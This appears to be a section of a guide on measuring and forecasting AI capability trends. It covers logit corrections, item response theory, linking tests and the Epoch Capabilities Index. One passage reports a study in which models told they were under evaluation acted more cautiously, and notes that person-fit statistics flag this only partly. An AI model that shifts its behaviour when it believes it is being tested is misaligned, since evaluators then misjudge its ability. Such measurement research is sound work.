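MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios* cites earlier work showing that adding one half to each cell minimizes the bias of a log odds ratio. It also describes another convention, which replaces 100 percent with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of tasks. For a perfect score on 100 tasks, the two methods give nearly the same result, 5.30 and 5.29 logits respectively.

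Neither figure measures the AI model's ability. Under the same rule, a perfect score on a test of 1,000 tasks becomes 7.6 logits, so the height of the last point on the chart depends on the number of tasks in the test. The rule also has to apply to every score in the series. It lowers 99 passes in 100 from 4.60 logits to 4.20, and a forecaster who corrected only the perfect score would calculate the step from 99 to 100 passes as 0.71 logits instead of 1.11.

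When a perfect score is the only result available, a lower bound is more honest than a point estimate. An AI model with a true pass rate of 97.0 percent would have a 5 percent chance of passing 100 tasks in a row. A forecaster who sees such a run can report with 95 percent confidence that the pass rate is at least 97.0 percent, or 3.5 logits, and draw an upward arrow from that value on a chart.

When fitting a trend, it is better not to transform the scores. Lin and Xu, writing about medical studies, recommend fitting the counts directly with a binomial model. For a benchmark, y is then the number of successes in n trials, each with probability σ(α + βt), where t is the date. The fitted line is still straight in logits, but a perfect score raises it by a finite amount and needs no correction. This also avoids a bias that comes from computing logits first and then fitting a weighted line.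 Near the top of the scale, a lucky AI model gets both a higher logit and a larger estimated error than an unlucky one. The weighted fit therefore gives it less weight, and the line comes out too low.

Some statisticians prefer the Freeman–Tukey transformation, which uses arcsines and keeps the error nearly constant. *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* found that it gave better intervals than the logit for extreme proportions. But the transformation has a finite maximum at 100 percent, so it can't give forecasters an unbounded scale.

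### Counting nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines: 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. The number of nines is the base-ten logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. With natural logarithms, ln(1/error) almost equals the logit at high pass rates. At 99 percent, for example, the values are 4.61 and 4.60. The two differ more at low pass rates, because ln(1/error) approaches zero as the pass rate does, while the logit falls without limit. ln(1/error) increases linearly with ability when each unit of ability removes the same proportion of the remaining failures.

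Fogelson and colleagues offer a reason why this scale might be more than a convenience. Suppose an AI model has to produce T tokens, the pieces of text in which language models write, to solve a task. Training compute C reduces the model's average error per token, which they measure as a loss L = A·C^(−α) after removing the part that no training can eliminate. The chance of getting one token right is then about e^(−L). If every token has to be right and the errors are independent, the chance of solving the task is

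accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−A·T·C^(−α))

This is Krajewski and colleagues' equation, with the task's length now inside the constant. When errors are rare, the failure rate is approximately LT, and therefore

ln(1/error) ≈ α·ln C − ln(AT)

Each time training compute grows by a given factor, the number of nines in the pass rate rises by the same amount. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

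The derivation gives a forecaster a reason to choose the scale before seeing a trend, which the logit alone does not. But it makes strong assumptions. An AI model that notices and repairs its mistakes can succeed without getting every token right. Real benchmarks also contain tasks of different lengths, and averaging over values of T changes the curve, just as averaging over difficulties did.

The same reasoning relates an AI model's error rate per step to the length of task it can finish. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the model completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 69-step task half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises these figures to 90 percent and 693 steps. At 0.01 percent, they are 99 percent and 6,931 steps. The second cut adds only nine points to the pass rate but again multiplies the task length by ten.

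Many bounded measures have an unbounded counterpart of this kind, Fogelson and colleagues argue, and the choice between them can reverse a conclusion about the gap between AI models. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training triples every year, with one whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the second developer follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. Starting both at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and using the constants from their example gives these results:

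| Measure | Leader and follower after 4 years | Gap | Leader and follower after 8 years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on one-hour tasks | 89% and 56% | 33 points | 99.8% and 92% | 7 points |
| Logit of that pass rate | 2.10 and 0.25 | 1.8 | 6.19 and 2.50 | 3.7 |
| 50% time horizon | 11.4 hours and 1.3 hours | 10 hours | 1,325 hours and 18 hours | 1,307 hours |

The follower is catching up by the first measure and falling behind by the other two. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylized estimates rather than forecasts, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact constants. They prove that if a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap must eventually shrink to zero, because both developers approach the same limit. A gap on a pass-rate chart may therefore close only because pass rates can't exceed 100 percent. On an unbounded measure, the gap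 generally persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The right measure depends on what people want from the AI model. Fogelson and colleagues describe one software engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours and another who wants it to work alone for as long as possible. The first gains little once the agent almost always succeeds between checks, while the second benefits from every cut in the error rate. The same distinction applies to safety. If most of the harm becomes possible once an AI model can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the pass rate on that procedure is the relevant measure, and a developer with a fixed budget may eventually reach that reliability too. If the harm from each failure grows as AI models become more capable, a falling failure rate can be misleading. For example, if failures halve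 every year and the harm from each one triples, the expected harm rises by half each year.

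## Estimating ability and item difficulty together with item response theory

A benchmark's total score doesn't show which tasks an AI model passed, so a forecaster who has only the total must assume how the tasks' difficulties are spread. With the result for every task, the forecaster can estimate the spread instead. Item response theory (IRT) fits one equation to the whole table of passes and failures, which has a row for each AI model and a column for each item. The common versions differ in how many numbers describe an item:

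| Version | Chance of success | Numbers per item |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter logistic (1PL), or Rasch | σ(θ − b) | Difficulty b |
| Two-parameter logistic (2PL) | σ(a(θ − b)) | Difficulty b, discrimination a |
| Three-parameter logistic (3PL) | c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)) | Difficulty b, discrimination a, guessing floor c |

As before, θ is the AI model's ability and σ is the logistic curve. In the 3PL, an AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds more than half the time because it can also guess. On a four-option question, its chance of success is 62.5 percent. A fourth parameter would add the ceiling used earlier to find wrong answer keys.

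### From a table of answers to a scale

The forecaster starts by deleting items that all the AI models passed or all failed, since these can't show differences between models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks and kept 5,067 of 5,255 items after this step. Their items test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth, so "ability" here means a tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards.

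The probability of the whole table, given the abilities and item parameters, is the product of the probabilities of every pass and failure. This assumes that for an AI model of given ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. Joint maximum likelihood chooses all the abilities and item parameters together to make the table as probable as possible. It does badly when there are many more items than AI models. With two models and thousands of items, the 1PL version puts the models about twice as far apart as they really are, because every added item brings another unknown difficulty.

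Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that abilities follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it, leaving only the item parameters to estimate. The software then holds those fixed and estimates each AI model's ability. This suits human exams, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks usually have thousands of items and few AI models, so estimating the item parameters requires more information than the responses provide.

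That support comes from priors, which are distributions of plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards the middle. Without a prior, an item that perfectly separates the stronger AI models from the weaker ones has no finite discrimination estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models in half, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 items that were most discriminating in one fit were as discriminating in the other. On HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, those items kept 38 percent of their discrimination without priors and 76 percent with them.

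The scale also needs a zero and a unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the discriminations in the 2PL. Software usually sets the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above the average AI model in that table. Adding new models and refitting can therefore change the old models' ability estimates.

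### Same pass rate, different ability

Four invented AI models each pass two of four items. Two items are sharp (discrimination 2) and two are blunt (discrimination 0.5). Each pair has an easy item (difficulty −1) and a hard item (difficulty 1). The 1PL column uses a discrimination of 1 for every item.

| AI model | Items passed | 1PL ability | 2PL ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both sharp items | 0 | 1.4 |
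| B | Both blunt items | 0 | −1.4 |
| C | Both easy items | 0 | 0 |
| D | Both hard items | 0 | 0 |

The most probable ability is the one that solves

Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where xⱼ is 1 if the AI model passed item j and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ(θ) is its predicted chance of passing. The left side adds up the discriminations of the items it passed, which gives 4 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for both C and D. In the 1PL every discrimination is 1, so the left side is just the number of passes. AI models that pass the same number of the same items must then get the same ability.

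When AI models take the same items, the 2PL gives extra credit only for solving discriminating items, as C and D show. The common explanation that IRT gives extra credit for solving hard items is therefore misleading.

Item difficulty matters when AI models take different items. In the 2PL fits of *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a model that scores 70 percent on hard items can receive a higher ability estimate than one that scores 90 percent on easy items.

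Although C and D get the same estimate, D's results are about 150 times less probable, because an AI model that passes the hard items should usually pass the easy ones too. Person-fit statistics flag such improbable patterns. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one by telling AI models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the statistic flagged 90 percent of runs in which the extra caution applied to one category of harm, but only 35 percent of runs in which it applied to every item. Caution on every item shifted the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, so a change in behaviour can look like a change in ability.

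Real AI models with equal pass rates can also get different ability estimates. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe two models that both scored 83.3 percent on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, but had 3PL abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher ability did better on harder items, which on this test also discriminated more. *Position* (2025) warns that such a result reflects a different definition of capability from accuracy, and that readers can misinterpret it unless the definition is explicit.

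Some evidence suggests that the extra detail isn't just noise. When Li and colleagues randomly split the WinoGrande items into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.943 using accuracy and 0.981 using ability. On HellaSwag, another commonsense test, using ability raised the correlation only from 0.994 to 0.996.

### How much the data can support

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether items differ in discrimination, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. They also compared the versions using AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The 2PL had a better AIC than the 1PL on all eight benchmarks, but the 1PL had the better BIC on seven. BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily here. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, and adding a ceiling as well improved it on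 none.

Items probably differ in discrimination, but the evidence about any particular item is weak. The 2PL adds a parameter for each of the 200 to 1,318 items in a benchmark, and the table has only about 170 AI models from which to estimate them. The usual significance calculations assume many more test-takers. Even with priors, the HarmBench items that discriminated most in one half of the AI models lost about a quarter of their discrimination in the other half. A forecaster should therefore fit both the 1PL and the 2PL, and distrust a bend in the trend that appears in only one of them.

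*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates item difficulties from 12 AI models, then repeats the fit with each one left out. The average correlations between difficulties from the full and reduced fits are at least 0.97. But each reduced fit shares 11 AI models with the full one, so the two would tend to agree even if a different set of 12 produced different difficulties. Comparing difficulties estimated from two separate halves of the AI models is a stricter test.

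Another option is to get more information from each answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both whether the answer was right and, when the evaluation system provides it, the probability that the AI model assigns to an answer option. This distinguishes a confident success from a lucky one, but it doesn't increase the number of AI models in the table.

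### Which items carry information

In the 2PL, the information an item provides about an AI model's ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. It is highest when ability equals difficulty:

| Ability minus difficulty | Information if a = 1 | Information if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The standard error of an ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. For identical items with a discrimination of 1, this reduces to the earlier formula for the standard error of a logit. A test would need about 550 items that are three units too easy to match the precision of 100 well-matched items. Higher discrimination makes an item more informative when its difficulty is near the AI model's ability, but even less informative when it is far too easy.

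Guessing also reduces the information an item gives about ability. On a four-option question with a discrimination of 1, it lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15 when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability, and from 0.045 to 0.006 when the item is three units too hard. A hard multiple-choice test therefore gives poor estimates of the abilities of weak early AI models, which makes the early part of a trend uncertain.

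Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used information to choose which items to give each AI model. They fitted the 2PL to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested saved versions of six other language models from different points in training, giving each the most informative unused item and updating its ability after every answer. If a test isn't saturated, versions from later in training should generally score higher, so they calculated the rank correlation between score and training progress:

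| Method | Correlation with 50 items | Correlation with 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 2PL ability on random items | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 2PL ability on chosen items | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With 50 items, changing the scale raised the correlation by 0.07, and choosing items at the right level of difficulty raised it by another 0.17. With 500 items, item choice mattered less because a large random sample already contains many informative items. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a correlation of 0.85, so the method's main advantage on this measure was that it needed fewer items.

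This approach still depends on the AI models used to calibrate the items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that it assigns effectively the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 language models solved. A stronger model would soon reach those items, and the scale wouldn't show which of them were harder.

### An AI model that solves everything

If an AI model passes every item, the probability of its results is a product of terms σ(a(θ − b)). Every term rises with θ, so a higher ability always fits better and no finite estimate fits best. This is the same problem as the infinite logit in the last section. IRT software still reports a finite estimate, which depends on the prior.

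Suppose every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and the prior for ability is a bell curve centred on 0. The most probable abilities are then:

| Standard deviation of the prior | 99 passes in 100 | 100 in 100 | 1,000 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| No prior | 4.6 | Infinite | Infinite |

Doubling the width of the prior raises the ability estimate for 100 passes in 100 by 1.1 units from the same data. The prior also pulls high ability estimates down more than middling ones. If the newest AI models are the strongest, this can make steady progress look like a slowdown.

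Li and colleagues use weighted likelihood, which corrects for bias and gives finite estimates without a prior for ability. When all items are identical with a discrimination of 1, it reduces to the earlier rule of adding half a success and half a failure, so 100 passes in 100 attempts again becomes 5.3.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 19 AI models with HarmBench scores between 95 and 100 percent had a broad range of abilities. Some spread is expected because 95 and 99 percent are 1.65 logits apart. This range doesn't mean the scale can separate two AI models that both pass every item.

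Written solutions might separate AI models that pass all the same items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this by treating past benchmarks as if they had saturated. For each half-year, it counts an item as saturated if the three best AI models from the previous half-year all passed it. Another AI model reads pairs of correct solutions to these items and judges which came from the more capable model. The paper calibrates these judgments on the older AI models and uses them to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder items.

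Across 16 AI models and four subject areas, the mean squared error was 0.26 (a typical error of about 0.5 units), compared with 1.37 (about 1.2 units) for a baseline that gave every new AI model the average ability of the previous group. This baseline is weak because it assumes no progress. Average coding ability rose by about one unit between the last two half-years, so a simple trend line might have had a much smaller error than the baseline.

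The method also failed when a new kind of AI model appeared. The first reasoning models in the study, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, came out in early 2025. The judgments underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. A forecaster using this method could therefore miss a sudden jump in ability.

### Joining an old test to a new one

A long trend usually needs more than one test, and separate fits have different zeros and units. To link them, the forecaster can use items that appear in both tests. Suppose three shared items have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale and −1, −0.5 and 0 on the new one. The old unit is half the size of the new one, and the conversion is

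old = 2 × new + 3

An AI model with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 6 on the old one. If the estimated ratio of the units were 2.2 instead of 2, with the averages of the shared items still matched, its ability on the old scale would be 6.4. The error grows with distance from the shared items, so it is largest for the newest and strongest AI models.

Shared AI models can also link separately fitted scales. Li and colleagues divided large benchmarks into groups of at least 100 items, fitted each group separately, and aligned the results using the AI models that had answered all the groups. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* instead estimates the item parameters once and holds them fixed when estimating abilities for each half-year. This keeps the scale constant as long as the items haven't changed.

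Forecasters have to link the old and new tests while both are still informative about the same AI models. The new fit gives no finite difficulty for an old item that every new model passes, and no finite ability for an old model that fails every item on the new test. Forecasters should therefore run the replacement test before the old one saturates.

Contamination distorts a link by making shared items look easier. Suppose a 1PL link uses five shared items, and two of them have leaked into the new AI models' training data, making each look two units easier. The average shift is 0.8 units, and the link adds all of it to every new model's estimated ability. If real progress is one unit a year, the leak overstates progress by almost ten months.

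Items can also change in relative difficulty without leaking, for example when they are translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 AI models a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven. They used the items whose difficulty ranks were most stable as anchors, then tested whether the others were harder or easier than in English. On average, 48.3 percent of the mathematics items and 31.8 percent of the MMLU items had shifted significantly. Discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty.

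The average size of the shift in the mathematics items was 1.14 units. If shifts of that size were random and followed a bell curve, a link through 20 items would have a standard error of about 0.3 units, and one through 200 items about 0.1. Shifts in the same direction wouldn't cancel, however many items the link used. These figures point to a risk for frontier trends but don't estimate its size, because translation may disturb items more than a new generation of AI models does, and the study included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

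Linking two scales through one item is especially fragile, because there is no way to check whether that item has shifted. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares a scale for hateful text built from human ratings with one built from AI ratings, and links them by shifting the human scale until a single shared item lines up. Two of the other items change rank between the scales, and the most extreme ones are much further apart on the AI scale. Using one of those items for the link instead would have put the whole human scale in a different place.

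Closely related AI models make a link look more precise than it is. Twenty models plus four near-copies of each provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated models. Hofmann and colleagues left out fine-tuned and merged language models because clusters of similar models could skew the fit. Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 AI models, but 321 belonged to a single family.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their short tests worked for newer AI models by calibrating items from ARC, a science exam, on models released before May 2024 and then testing later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error was measured against ability on the full set of items, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal a shift in the items themselves.

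Errors build up when a trend needs several links. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.3 units have a combined standard error of 0.6. If contamination adds 0.3 units at every link, the total error is 1.2 units, which makes progress look faster than it was. A forecaster can check for this by linking through different sets of items, or by running a few old and new AI models on a private test that none of them could have seen.

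All of these methods assume that one number can describe an AI model's ability on the items in the fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation in ability across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77 percent. When Hofmann and colleagues put six benchmarks on one scale, the estimated ability of Amber-6.7B, a small language model, rose during training even as the model became less truthful. They got better results by fitting each benchmark separately, which gives a forecaster six trends instead of one.

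## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Item response theory needs a result for every task, but developers usually publish one percentage per benchmark. A capability index needs only those percentages. When one benchmark saturates, results on harder ones extend the scale.

In an early attempt, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to a table of AI models' benchmark scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the first of these sums, or components, can serve as an ability score. According to Ho and colleagues, a handful of components explained much of the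 variation, and within some model families they rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

The standard form of the method needs a score for every model on every benchmark. But few people run old AI models on new benchmarks, so the oldest and newest models often have no benchmark in common.

### Fitting a table that is mostly empty

Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each benchmark as a single item in the equation from the first section, score = σ(α(C − D)). Each AI model has one unknown, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and slope α. Their 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks give 255 unknowns, which they estimate from 1,324 scores. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five are missing.

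Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different prompts and software tools. When a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the best. They dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The slope here reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When they vary widely, the score rises slowly with capability, so the slope is low. The equation does not allow for a minimum score from guessing or a maximum score below 100 percent, and it fits badly when a benchmark's tasks cluster at separate difficulty levels.

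The fitting software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values that works much like the priors in item response theory. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale's zero and unit. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

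Fitting by squared error gives saturated benchmarks very little influence. Near 95 percent, a small change in capability moves the predicted score about a fifth as much as it does near 50 percent. Because the errors are squared, a score of 95 percent carries about 1/28 as much information as a score of 50 percent on a benchmark with the same slope. An AI model's position on the scale therefore depends mostly on benchmarks where it scores near 50 percent.

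It is hard to tell from the data which link function is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it did about as well as the logistic curve. Both had a typical error of about ten percentage points. The choice matters less here than on a single test, since an AI model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another.

### Comparing AI models that never took the same test

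Suppose an old AI model took only an easy test, a new one took only a hard test, and a third, released between them, took both. If both tests have a slope of 1, the chain works like this:

1. The old model scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Call this 0.
2. The middle model scores 88 percent on the easy test. The logit is 2, so its capability is 2.
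3. The middle model scores 27 percent on the hard test. The logit is −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
4. The new model scores 73 percent on the hard test. The logit is 1, so its capability is 4.

The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one. The equation also predicts two scores that nobody measured, 98 percent for the new model on the easy test and 5 percent for the old model on the hard one.

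The distance of 4 depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard test's slope were 0.5, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 4 and the new model a capability of 6. Determining which slope is right takes a second linking model, because the capability gap between the two linking models should be the same on both tests. If their logits differ by 1 on the easy test and by 0.5 on the hard test, the hard test's slope is half the easy test's.

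Sampling error also builds up along the chain. If each test has 100 tasks and the slopes are known, the distance estimated from the four scores has a standard error of 0.49 and a 95% interval of about 3 to 5.

Specialization is harder to deal with. Suppose the hard test is a coding test and the middle model's developer concentrated on coding, so it scores 50 percent there instead of 27. The chain then puts the hard test's difficulty at 2 and the new model's capability at 3, one unit too low. Adding linking models from other developers would correct this, provided they don't all specialize in the same way, but adding more tasks to either test wouldn't.

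In the real data, sparse overlap affected individual capability estimates more than the overall trend. When Ho and colleagues included AI models with fewer benchmark results, more models received implausibly high or low estimates. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate of the yearly rise at the frontier was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 in the full data, and 95 percent of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

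Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Suppose the best AI model scores 1 percent on a new exam. The logit is −4.6, which puts the exam's difficulty 4.6 units above that model's ability if the slope is 1 and 2.3 units above it if the slope is 2. Until some model scores much higher, the results can fit either a high difficulty with a shallow slope or a lower difficulty with a steeper one. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimated difficulty of such an exam is therefore a poor basis for forecasting when AI will solve it.

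### Trends over time and with compute

The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Still, the capability of AI models that set a new record at release rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Two lines fit somewhat better than one. The best breakpoint was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

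They also compared capability with training compute, F, using the equation

C = k·ln F + b

Here k is the capability gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

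The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Each generation contributed only four AI models, the three values of k ran from 0.12 to 0.20, and the resulting estimates of the yearly fall in required compute ranged from no change to fiftyfold. Still, capability is roughly linear in log compute, which is some evidence for the scale that doesn't depend on dates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. It keeps the same equation but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is about 0.84 units higher, a gap of 20 ECI points. Their trend of 0.55 units a year therefore equals about 13 ECI points a year.

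The current index uses Bayesian estimation. In Ho and colleagues' paper, an error bar shows how far one capability can move before the fitting error rises by 5 percent, so it doesn't give the probability that the capability lies within that range. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The software now draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. The published index is the average over these draws, with an interval that covers the middle 90 percent. A forecaster can estimate the probability that one AI model is better than another from the share of draws in which it has the higher capability.

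According to Epoch AI's documentation, capability and difficulty have flat priors, and the data set the typical size of the slopes and of the noise. Scores follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation around it is

2s·√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50 percent. The noise shrinks towards either end of the range, so high scores count for more than they did under least squares. A score near 95 percent now carries roughly a fifth of the information of one near 50 percent, instead of 1/28.

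This also makes an uncorrected ceiling more harmful. Suppose wrong answer keys limit an AI model to 93 percent on a benchmark where the equation predicts 99. If s is 0.1, the expected noise at 99 percent is two points, so the score is three standard deviations below the prediction. To account for it, the fit has to lower the model's estimated capability, flatten the benchmark's slope or raise its noise level. Under least squares, with a typical error of ten points at every score, the same shortfall would have little effect on the fit.

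Slopes differ widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. At 14 points a year, ARC-AGI would separate frontier models well for about 11 months and WeirdML for two and a half years.

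The table gives the two anchors and some of the record scores up to November 2025, from the data behind Epoch AI's frontier trend and its analysis of the 2024 acceleration.

| AI model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
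| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro's interval covers about half a year of progress at the recent rate. It extends further above the estimate than below it, as expected when few benchmarks are hard enough to limit the estimate from above. The anchors have no interval because Epoch AI defines their values, but the unit of the scale depends on the estimated capability gap between them. If that gap were 10 percent too large, an AI model that should score 170 would score about 166.

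The index can stay useful after any one benchmark saturates, but it still needs other benchmarks that haven't. Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A very strong model that scored above 90 percent on all but three of its benchmarks would get no index value, and the frontier trend would be missing its highest point.

### How much one number can describe

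On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single number explained an average of 81 percent of the variance. But the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted, and several Claude models did worse.

Burnham (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, applied principal component analysis to nearly the same data. Two components explained most of the variance. The first roughly matched the general scale. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

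A strong first component is partly a result of comparing AI models from different years. Later models tend to be better at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 0.4 units across several years of models, and each model's coding ability departs from its general level with a standard deviation of 0.15. General capability then accounts for 88 percent of the variance in coding ability. The ten best AI models in Ho and colleagues' study were all within about 0.2 units of each other, which suggests a standard deviation of perhaps 0.06. Among models that close together, with the same 0.15 spread in coding ability around their general level, general capability would account for only 14 percent of the variance. A capability index is therefore much better at describing progress over years than at comparing the leading models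 at any one time.

The choice of benchmarks also defines what "general" means. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding data. Adding many tests of the same skill similarly increases that skill's weight. If an AI model's coding ability is 0.3 units above its overall level and its other abilities are 0.3 below, the deviations cancel across five coding benchmarks and five others of equal influence. Adding ten more coding benchmarks would raise the model's estimated capability by about 0.15 units, or three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. If developers focus on coding while test-makers write more coding benchmarks, the index will rise faster than it would with a fixed mix of skills.

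The obvious remedy is to give each AI model two or more capabilities and let each benchmark weight them differently. However, a second axis would add a capability for each of the 179 AI models and a weight for each of the 38 benchmarks, cutting the number of scores per unknown from about five to fewer than three. The axes also have no fixed direction, so "general capability and Claudiness" and "coding and mathematics" could both describe the same fit. Epoch AI takes the simpler approach of publishing separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, so a forecaster can check whether a bend in the general trend also appears in them.

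Developers may also distort capability estimates by tuning their AI models to the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks whose scores the major developers had published and from the rest. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large.

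### Developers' own indices

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company has published estimates of its acceleration in system cards, the documents that accompany new AI models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model.

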